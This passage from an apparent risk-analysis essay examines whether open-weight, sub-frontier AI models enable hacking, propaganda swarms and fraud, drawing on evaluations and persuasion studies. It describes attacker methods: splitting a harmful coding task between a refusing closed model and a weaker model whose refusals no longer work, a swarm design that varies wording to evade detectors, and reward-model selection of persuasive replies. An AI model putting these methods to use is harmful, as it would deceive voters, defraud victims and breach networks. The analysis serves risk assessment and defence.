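They then assembled their own harness from separate parts, which added 7.4 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The most useful part was a set of helper agents with jobs designed for the task, which added 5.9 and 4.5 points respectively. Helpers with general roles, such as designing the software or writing tests, lowered the scores. These gains are useful, but to get them an operator has to understand the job well enough to divide it properly, or find a harness built by someone who does.

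Other comparisons from 2026 disagree about how much the choice matters:

- *Harness-Bench* (2026) found gaps of 5 to 9.5 points between the best and worst harness for nine models, and 39 points for a Qwen model. With its best harness, the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 70.3, against 73.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks in several languages, changing the harness moved GLM-5.1 by less than one point. It moved Qwen3.6-35B, a model just above the limit for a small one, from 67 to 79 per cent. That is better than Claude Opus 4.8 did in its worst harness (70 per cent) but well short of its best (92 per cent).
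- *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three harnesses on AI research tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 Code finished in the same order every time. The best of each model's three runs hardly changed, though Kimi's average improved.

The result for Kimi suggests that the harness made the model steadier without enabling it to do anything new. In the formula, p went up and the task threshold stayed the same. A harness can also change c. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compared 66 model-harness pairings and found that the same model could cost several times more under one harness than under another, and that spending more did not reliably raise the score.

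### Groups of weak agents

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) thought a group of agents could do something that none of its members can, just as termites build mounds that no single termite could. They called their discussion "necessarily quite speculative" and knew of no case among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk. Anderson considers the agents that later broke into Hugging Face to be such a case, but they ran a model close to the frontier.

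A better precedent for weak models is a 2024 experiment by Jones and colleagues, which Hammond and colleagues describe. It paired Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refused harmful requests, with Llama 2 70B, a weaker open-weight model whose refusals no longer worked. The models succeeded at producing insecure code less than 3 per cent of the time separately and 43 per cent of the time together, because the stronger model did the difficult parts that looked innocent and the weaker one did the rest. A weak model can thus pass a task threshold with a stronger model's help, but the operator then needs access to a closed model, and its developer may notice him.

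Groups of similar agents do well on some tasks and badly on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups that had the same computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a group with a central coordinator did 81 per cent better than one agent. On planning tasks, where each step limits the next, every kind of group did worse than one agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. Adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could succeed more than about 45 per cent of the time, so weaker agents have more to gain from working in groups. Errors multiplied 17-fold in groups whose members worked unchecked, compared with about fourfold in groups with a coordinator. These findings are rough guides, because the study used closed models and its equations explain only about 37 per cent of the variation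 in results.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that weaker models also work together less well. In the search for software flaws described earlier, a team of agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws when left to work for longer, and a team running Opus 4.8 found 41. Anthropic also asked groups of four agents to make a decision, with the crucial facts divided among them. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups running other Claude models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, even though a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. An operator can avoid this problem by having the harness collect the facts and pass them to one agent, but only if he knows which facts to collect.

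### Jobs for volume and jobs for ability

Cheap attempts are worth little when there are few targets. Suppose an expensive model succeeds half the time, a cheap one succeeds 2 per cent of the time, and each target allows only one attempt because people grow wary after a clumsy approach. With $8,500 and unlimited targets, the cheap model gets 143 successes and the expensive model gets 50. With only fifty targets, the cheap model gets one success and the expensive model gets 25.

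Detection has a similar effect. If every attempt carries a chance d of ending the whole campaign, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the operator can expect about 1/d attempts and p/d successes, as long as he can afford that many attempts. The comparison between models then depends only on their success rates, not their prices. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure per attempt, the expensive model would get about 500 successes and the cheap one 20. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so runs on them cannot show how detectable a weak model's failures would be on a real network.

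Making many attempts with a weaker model therefore suits short jobs with many possible targets, where a failure does little to set the attacker back and a success is easy to recognise. Examples include first approaches to fraud victims, attacks through known flaws and, if small models write persuasively enough, posts from fake accounts. A more capable model matters more in long jobs with few targets, where one mistake alerts the defenders, such as a break-in at a particular well-guarded company. Uren (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He argued in June that "workaday hacking" no longer needed a frontier model, but that open-weight models could not yet run whole campaigns by themselves.

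One campaign can include both kinds of job. A fraudster might use a weaker model to approach 100,000 strangers and a stronger one, or a person, to talk to the 200 who reply. If he used the weaker model for both, he would still get the 200 replies but would lose some of those people during the conversation.

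## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

How much of a campaign an operator can hand to an open-weight model depends on how capable these models are, which changes every few months. The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Published estimates range from about two to ten months, and much of the spread is due to different methods.

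### Measuring a lag

Raschka uses the common method, which counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on the same index. By this count, Llama 3.1 405B trailed the frontier by 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 by 130, Kimi K3 by 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro by 64. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, trailed by 175 days.

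The measured lag depends on which dates are used. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither it nor the closed model it had matched changed in between. A lag measured to the present day therefore keeps growing until a better open-weight model arrives. Moonshot AI had launched the model in October, before publishing the weights, and using the launch date gives a shorter lag. The start date is also uncertain, because, as Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

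Epoch AI, a research group that merges many benchmarks into one score, measures the gap in points as well as months. In October 2025 it put the average gap at 7 points, or three months, and it has since put the average for the period starting in January 2026 at 8 points, or four months. Eight points is roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. Points don't convert into months at a fixed rate, because the frontier moves in jumps and several companies take turns leading it.

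Mozilla found that open-weight models trail closed models by about 4.4 months, based on data on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by the hours a skilled human would need. Among closed models, this length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag is 0.8 of a doubling, and a closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2⁰·⁸) as an open-weight model of the same date can.

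The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Testers have placed a single model, GLM-5.2, anywhere from three to seven months behind.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| CAISI's overall assessment | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| AISI's long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

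*How far behind is open-source AI?* gives the shortest of these figures, putting DeepSeek V4-Pro 2.2 months behind the frontier. The lag varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

*How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 6 months on those with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. It found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. A likely reason the lag is longer on private tests is that developers tune their models to the public ones, deliberately or not. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspected this of Kimi K3, which scored very well but seemed brittle to him. Defrauding someone or attacking an unfamiliar network is more like a private test than a public one,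 so the longer lag may be more realistic for an operator.

Trends in the lag also depend on the test. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a line through two years of scores on Artificial Analysis's general index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December. He didn't believe this result. When he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was flat at just under five months, and he noted that much of the models' overall improvement had been in coding. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Mozilla's figures show task lengths doubling every 3.9 months among open-weight models. If that trend and the frontier's trend both continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months, but Dborin's example is a good reason not to rely on that estimate.

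### AISI's July 2026 study

General indexes are a weak guide to particular harms, and hacking is the only harmful skill where anyone has closely tracked the lag. In July 2026, AISI measured the lag with short tasks and long simulated attacks.

The 70 short tasks each tested a specific skill, such as reverse engineering, cryptography or attacking a website. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suited somebody technical with little security background, 25 an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had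 been 6 to 10 months.

The main simulated attack, called The Last Ones, takes place on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking even when it was new.

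AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months applies only to the best open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro is attractive because it costs little to run, but it is more than seven months behind the frontier on long attacks.

Clark thinks the longer lag on long attacks shows that open-weight models lack some general quality that the best closed ones have. A simpler explanation is that small differences in reliability per step compound over 32 steps. AISI's results cannot show which explanation is right, because a stalled run looks the same whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of its plan. AISI treats its simulated networks as weaker evidence than its short tasks because it has fewer networks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

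These networks had no active defenders or defensive software, so they allow a fair comparison of two models but are weak evidence of whether either could break into a real company.

CAISI was less impressed by GLM-5.2, which it thought was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The two agencies' findings are compatible because the frontier had moved a long way in the four months between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2. In April 2026, AISI had seen some of its largest jumps in capability so far, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It said in July that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat them.

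### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and UK AISI and CAISI published a joint test of it a week later. On The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models had completed it six and seven times in ten. TechInformed pointed out that later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the step counts somewhat understate the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models.

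The gap was wider on ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test that uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it completes. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76 per cent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never reached the last and most serious stage, which is running arbitrary code on the target. The American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, though the testers had switched off safeguards that the public versions have.

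*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private testing firm Irregular, reached a similar conclusion. It judged Kimi K3 substantially more reliable than GLM-5.2 on long tasks, but Kimi K3 solved none of the problems in the firm's hardest set.

Kimi K3 was weak at hacking even though it was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index at release, so its general lag was a poor guide to its lag in hacking. The Decoder suggested that Moonshot AI may have trained it largely on answers from Anthropic's models about general knowledge, programming and agent work. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused the company of doing this. A model trained that way might learn little beyond what the answers covered. Clark's suspicion about tuning to benchmarks would explain the pattern equally well.

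By October the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They put the lag at six to seven months and warn that some scores come from only a few tests. The leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 171. Epoch AI counted back from October, whereas AISI had counted from one release to another, so some of the apparent increase in the lag since July may just be the time that GLM-5.3 had already been out.

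### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the December tests

AISI answered the question it had left open in July with *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December. It compared Moonshot AI's newest model with Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 was not Anthropic's best model by then, but AISI took it to represent the closed frontier of June 2026.

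The first network, Doing Life, belongs to an imaginary small company that follows basic security advice and runs antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed them all in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two of ten (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). On average, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached step 20 and Mythos 5 reached step 19 (Faisal, 2026, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*). In a harder version, the model starts outside the network with no passwords and can attack only one vulnerable website. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts, while Mythos 5 never got past step 21.

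Neither model completed the hardest network, Zero Energy, in twelve attempts. Its designers had not built in a route through it, and a security review had found none. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, completed it.

With so few attempts, "comparable" is a loose description. A true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent could plausibly produce three successes in ten, so one model could be much better than the other without the test showing it. Twelve failures on Zero Energy are compatible with a true success rate of up to 22 per cent. This time AISI did not test whether the models could write new exploits, where Kimi K3 had been weakest. The networks again had no active defenders, human or automated, and no penalty for setting off alerts.

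AISI reported that each successful attack run cost about $42, not counting failed runs. If failed runs cost as much, an operator pays about $140 per success at a 30% success rate and about $420 at 10%.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, or closer to five counting to the release of its weights. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while openly available models had become more capable. The spring's jump therefore reached open-weight models on the usual schedule, even though Moonshot AI had cut hacking data before releasing the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

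### When the same ability fits on a laptop

Kimi K3 needs a data centre, which most would-be fraudsters do not have, so they face a further delay until a small model can do the same things. Puri's leaderboard study, described earlier, found that the model size needed for a given average score fell about tenfold in a year. At that rate, it would take about two years for a model with 30 billion parameters to match one with 2.8 trillion.

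In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated a shorter lag, finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Epoch measured this lag from the frontier, so it includes the months that large open-weight models need to catch up.

Neither figure is safe to apply to the models of late 2026. Puri's data end before those models were released, and his tenfold fall was for a low target, so the fall may be slower for harder abilities. Epoch AI's finding is more than a year old. Both figures concern general ability, and if small models have the same weakness as Kimi K3, their lag in hacking would be longer. More recent results in *PolyWorkBench* suggest that models near the size of Qwen3.6-35B had stayed fairly close to the frontier in routine office work. With a good harness, Qwen3.6-35B outperformed a poorly equipped Claude Opus 4.8.

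### The lag and the task threshold

A four-month lag can matter a great deal for one harm and not at all for another. If closed models first pass a task's threshold on date t, and the lag for that kind of task is L, open-weight models should pass it at about t + L. If that date is in the future, L estimates how long the task will stay out of reach after closed models can do it. If the date has passed, an operator can already download a model that does the task, however far ahead the frontier is.

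If an open-weight model can already write a convincing first message to a fraud victim, a longer lag will not take that ability away. The same is true of attacking a small network like Doing Life, which has basic protections but no active defenders. Kimi K3.1 Pro can break into Doing Life some of the time, but it cannot yet complete an attack on a network like Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by October 2026, so with a lag of four to seven months, the first open-weight model able to complete Zero Energy would arrive between about February and May 2027.

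Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a similar but less precise forecast. Martin reports that it expects open-weight models will probably reach the level of the present closed frontier at some point in 2027. The wider range seems sensible because the lag for one skill can be much longer than the average, as Kimi K3's failures on ExploitBench suggest. A first success also doesn't mean that a model can succeed regularly. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in most of theirs. The forecast also assumes that companies such as Moonshot AI will keep publishing their best weights.

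None of these studies measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier in fraud or propaganda, where the argument about coordinated acts is strongest, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. For fraud and propaganda, testing whether today's open-weight models are good enough to cause harm is more useful than measuring how far behind they are.

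Whether a model is "sub-frontier" is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it is. If the lag stays the same while the frontier advances, open-weight models advance just as quickly. The best open-weight models of July and December 2026 were both sub-frontier, but the July model stalled about a third of the way through a simulated attack, while the December model could match the best closed models of June.

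The lag gives defenders time to use closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get an equivalent model. For the abilities that Mythos 5 had in June, defenders had between four and five months. They have no time left to prepare for anything an open-weight model can already do. They may have longer against an attacker who can only use a laptop.

Defenders who cannot use the closed model also have less time. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos, so a hospital in France could have had less time than an American one. Even with access, four or five months may not be enough. A jump like the one in the spring of 2026 gives defenders more weaknesses to repair, but no more time to repair them if the lag stays the same.

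## Influence campaigns and fraud

Propaganda and fraud both depend on impersonating and persuading people, which takes different skills from breaking into a network. Premise 2 requires sub-frontier models to be good enough at this to be useful. A campaign also needs people to target, and there is much less evidence about that.

### What limited the Internet Research Agency

In 2016, employees of Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Americans on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the agency's posts, and researchers later found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, use this as their example of an influence campaign before generative AI. They think relying on people limited the agency, because people cost money, can work only so fast and can test only so many versions of a message.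 They add that the agency wanted to spread distrust too, so the campaign may not have failed entirely.

Cheaper labour would have removed only some of these limits. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of views of the agency's posts, so writing ten times as many might only have shown more posts to the people who were already reading them.

### How a swarm is supposed to work

In a January 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and 21 co-authors say they think AI agents could get round the human limits. They define a malicious swarm as a group of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals, adapt to people's reactions and work across platforms with little human oversight. The mechanism has five steps.

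1. Each agent runs an account with a believable photo, its own way of speaking and a memory of past conversations. Over months it comes to look like an ordinary member of a community.
2. The swarm maps who talks to whom, picks communities that seem open to its message, and adapts the message to their slang and beliefs.
3. The agents pursue one goal but vary their wording and timing, with occasional instructions from a central program. A detector that looks for copied text or simultaneous posts then has less to find.
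4. They record likes and replies, test many versions of a message, and spread the successful ones through the group.
5. People see the same opinion from many accounts that seem unconnected, or even politically opposed. They conclude that most people hold it, move towards it and repeat it to others.

The fifth step, false consensus, is what would make the harm greater than the sum of the individual posts.

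The article reports no new experiments. It documents some of the ingredients: language models have changed deeply held beliefs in laboratory studies, and deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. It documents no swarm that carried out all five steps. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms to democracy "conditional claims", which depend partly on whether platforms keep rewarding coordinated posting.

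The closest human evidence for the fifth step comes from *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026). AI agents with no special role in a mixed group changed which conventions the group settled on, through many small adjustments by both people and agents. Where groups converged most strongly, they chose more abstract expressions, and people became less resistant to expressions that came from the AI. But the experiment used a simple network without the separate communities and opinion leaders of real social media. People may also give up a favourite expression more readily than a political belief.

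### Whether small models can persuade

Persuasion is the best-tested part of the argument. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (2024, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten American policy issues. They tested these on 25,982 adults, some of whom instead read a message by a human or no message. A message from a model of average size moved readers 5.8 percentage points towards its position. Persuasiveness rose by about 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in model size.

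In one study, Qwen1.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo, which were then at the frontier, though this does not show that the models were equally persuasive. The researchers assumed that the two closed models had 300 billion parameters, and their fitted line predicts that a model of that size would be 4.7 points more persuasive than one with 7 billion. Qwen1.5-7B therefore did better than its size predicted, but some of that may be due to chance.

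The larger models' advantage seems to have come merely from doing what the researchers asked. The team scored each model out of three for writing coherently, staying on topic and arguing for the assigned side. It estimated that models scoring two or less persuaded nobody, while persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. The frontier models already scored three. After the team adjusted for this score, model size no longer made a significant difference. Writing a persuasive message thus has a task threshold, which some small models had passed by 2024.

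Holding a conversation is harder, because the model has to answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study involving Britain's AI Security Institute, reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The next table shows how much various changes added to the persuasive effect.

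| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| A second model choosing the most persuasive of a Llama model's draft replies | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the individual | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuning a Llama model on persuasive conversations | 0.3 (not significant) |

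The second row matters most for open-weight models. Llama 3.1 8B, small enough to run on a laptop, shifted people's views by about 6 points on its own and by about 9 with the second model's help, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg likewise concludes in the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that, with further training, a tiny model anyone can obtain may persuade as well as the largest closed ones.

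The small model relied on a second model, called a reward model. At each turn the small model wrote at least twelve replies, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations with real people. To repeat this privately, an operator would need an open-weight reward model, which the study did not test, and a large number of conversations with people whose opinions the operator could measure. A newer version of GPT-4o, from March 2025, shifted opinions by 11.8 points.

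A simpler method may make models more persuasive. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) found that fairly light training on pairs of claims and arguments raised a model's persuasiveness by 0.3 standard deviations. Hackenburg and colleagues had found that fine-tuning had almost no effect. The two studies used different training material, so the disagreement is unresolved.

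Newer closed models may also have become more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven closed models from 2025 on 19,145 people. On one immigration question, a chat with a model raised support for the policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. An earlier test with Claude 3.5, in a similar setting, had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to gains in general capability. But Grok 4, a strong general model, was the least persuasive of the four models in the first experiment, so general capability is at best a rough guide to persuasiveness. The study included no open-weight models. By late 2026 the best of these scored higher than every 2025 model on general capability indexes, but that does not show that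 they are as persuasive.

These experiments paired one persuader with one listener, so they cannot show whether a group of agents that agree with one another is more persuasive than the same number of agents working separately.

### Rehearsals on a simulated public

Researchers cannot ethically test a swarm on a real electorate, so they have built artificial electorates. Three studies used models at or near the size that an ordinary operator could run.

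Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested the first step of the mechanism, keeping up an identity. He gave four models eight political personas, such as a sarcastic far-right one, and had them reply to 180 Reddit discussions. Three were open-weight models of 24 to 30 billion parameters, and the fourth was the version of Gemini that runs inside Chrome. They produced 11,520 replies and never refused. Another copy of one of the models marked the replies and typically gave them a little over 4 out of 5 for staying in character. The choice of persona made more difference than the choice of model. When the models had to answer a counter-argument, the share of far-left and far-right replies that counted as extreme rose from 42–64 per cent to 69–85 per cent.

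Olejnik did not measure persuasion, and no human checked the marks. He also thinks the personas could be detected because they are more consistent than real people.

Coordination, the third step, also seems to need little ability. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B to run ten campaigners and forty ordinary users on an imitation of Twitter. The campaigners had to promote a candidate and a hashtag. In one version they knew only the goal, in a second they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met regularly to agree on a strategy.

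When the campaigners knew who their teammates were, the share of their reposts that went to one another's posts rose from 82 per cent to 96 per cent, and strategy meetings did not increase it further. Ordinary users reposted each campaign post 0.75 times on average in the first version, 1.02 in the second and 1.19 in the third, but the campaigners did not reach a more varied audience. Their posts also resembled one another far more than ordinary users' posts did, a similarity that platforms could look for. Orlando and colleagues ran each version only three times, and the campaigners made up a fifth of the network's fifty users.

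*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger simulation, which covers a whole campaign from reconnaissance to revising the message. It used 1,000 campaign accounts to influence 10,000 simulated civilians, and compared the results with runs that had no campaign. The model was Gemma 4 31B, which is just over the size limit for a small model, though it ran on data-centre hardware. Over 13 pairs of runs, trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. In a separate campaign, trust in public institutions fell by 0.34.

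These shifts follow from assumptions built into the simulation. Whenever a civilian sees a relevant post, his opinion moves by

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

where p is how persuasive the model judges the post to be, τ is the civilian's trust in its source, and r shrinks as he sees the same post again. The other terms set how easily he and the opinion in question can move, which way the post points, and how confident the judge is. Doubling λ, the rate at which an opinion can change, would roughly double the effect. Olejnik and colleagues say plainly that their results do not estimate persuasion in the real world. The campaign also had one fake account for every ten civilians. On a platform with ten million users, that would mean a million fake accounts.

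Simulated civilians are also a poor substitute for people when their starting opinions are unrealistic. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked six models to predict how 391 British participants would change their minds after reading Reddit comments. Most of the models were unbiased on average when given a participant's real starting opinion, but adding age, sex and personality did not reliably help. Pohl and colleagues conclude that simulations without realistic starting opinions are unreliable, and that most simulations of social media lack them.

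The simulations therefore support the claim that modest open-weight models can carry out the tasks of a campaign, but they are weak evidence that the campaign would succeed.

### What the content would cost

Puri used four past cases to estimate how much computing campaigns need. He broke the cases into text, image and audio tasks, measured what each task required on a V100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip from 2017, and varied the assumptions many times.

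| Campaign | Material he assumed | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud against Ubiquiti, 2015 | 2,500 to 25,000 emails and two images | 15 to 30 days |
| Brexit botnet | 50,000 to 100,000 posts | 15 to 30 days |
| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | Transcribing the victim, writing a reply and speaking it | 1 to 2 seconds per exchange |
| DeepNude, an app that made fake nudes | 75,000 to 150,000 images | 50 to 100 days |

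The hardware has to finish all the tasks within the time allowed, so a slow campaign can run on a slow machine, but a phone call needs immediate replies. Even after Puri raised his upper estimates tenfold to allow for overlooked work, every campaign could run on ten V100s, which he notes would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. A single V100 or a high-end Apple desktop chip could handle much of the estimated range for every campaign.

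Influence campaigns require very little text by current standards. A hundred thousand posts of a hundred tokens each total ten million tokens, a tenth of what AISI allowed for one attempt at a simulated network attack.

Puri measured how fast small models can produce the material, and he concedes that they have not been proven able to carry out the campaigns. He also left out things an operator cannot generate, such as accounts. The fraudster in his simulation already controls the company email accounts he needs, and the Brexit botnet already has 13,000 Twitter accounts. The DeepNude case is not mass-coordinated harm, since the app's users mostly acted separately. The calculation shows that limits on computing would not stop campaigns of this kind. The remaining obstacles are making the text convincing and getting people to see it.

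### Recorded operations

Investigators can seldom tell which model wrote a piece of propaganda. The cases they can trace mostly involve closed models, because the developers can see what users do. By 2024, for example, OpenAI had confirmed that several states had used its models in covert influence operations. An operation that runs a model on its own machines leaves the developer no record, so counts of known cases probably understate the use of open-weight models by an unknown amount. Olejnik argues that a covert operation has good reason to avoid another company's servers, where it risks discovery and disruption.

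Puri also found that reports of attacks rarely name the model used. His one clear example of small-model misuse, the original DeepNude app, was not an influence campaign. It ran on a variant of pix2pix, a lightweight image program.

Some influence operations may not be aimed at human readers. The pro-Russian Pravda network duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and attract few human visitors. Schroeder and colleagues think the network mainly wants its articles to be collected as training data for AI models, in the hope that later models will repeat its claims. If so, it needs to publish a lot of text but needs hardly any people to read it.

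### The shortage of attention

Sceptics mainly object that content was never scarce. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) lists four conditions for a propagandist to succeed with a language model: the model exists, the propagandist can access it, they can distribute its output, and the output affects its target. Open weights meet the first two conditions. The other two depend on trusted accounts, what platforms choose to show, and the attention of readers who have many other things to look at.

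If a campaign reaches a share s of the public and moves those people by e points, the average shift across the public is s × e. A campaign that reaches 1 per cent of people and moves them by 6 points therefore shifts the average by 0.06 points. Raising the effect to 9 points, as the reward model did for Llama, increases the average shift to 0.09, while doubling the audience instead increases it to 0.12. Even *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) cites a preprint titled "For digital mass persuasion, exposure matters more than persuasiveness".

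The effects may also be smaller outside the laboratory. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they say that perhaps the most important limit on their findings is that it is unclear how many people would choose to have a long, fact-filled argument with a machine. Participants did talk for seven turns on average, when two would have earned the fee. But a month later, only 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

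*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports the most direct test, a field experiment. The small effect fits a long record of disappointing results for human campaigners. The paper cites one study that found minimal persuasive effects from campaign contact in 49 field experiments on general elections, and another that found small effects from political advertising in 59 experiments, regardless of the message or audience.

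Defenders of the swarm argument reply that if a swarm stays in a community for months, its accounts might earn the trust that older botnets lacked, and the agents could then distribute their own content. This is plausible, but nobody has demonstrated it on a real platform. Defenders also argue that false consensus works by changing what people think others believe, which doesn't require long arguments, so an experiment on persuasion could miss this effect.

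The third reply is stronger, because some campaigns do not need to persuade the public. Schroeder and colleagues describe swarms that harass a journalist or politician with thousands of tailored messages. The target will probably see many of them, and the campaign succeeds if that person withdraws from public life. The harm comes directly from the volume and coordination of the messages, and a small model can write abusive messages.

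The shortage of attention also limits campaigns that use frontier models, so the objection leaves premise 2 mostly intact for propaganda. Small models can write and coordinate well enough to run a campaign. The objection does weaken premise 1, which says that such campaigns do serious harm. On present evidence, a mass shift in political opinion is the least certain of the harms in this section, and harassment is more plausible.

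### Why fraud may differ

A fraudster makes money even if he deceives only one person, so he needs far less reach than a propagandist, who achieves almost nothing by changing one mind. People who don't respond don't matter to him. An audience as narrow as the Internet Research Agency's would suit him well if it contained the most trusting 1 per cent of users.

Labour costs used to limit low-value scams. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) points out that a scam worth a few dollars a time is profitable only at scale, which meant hiring people to talk to victims. Suppose a successful scam brings in $10. If each conversation costs $2 in wages, one in five must succeed for the fraudster to break even. If a model handles each conversation for 5 cents, one in 200 is enough. These prices are hypothetical, but they show how a fraudster can profit from using a clumsy model where hiring a skilled employee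 would lose money.

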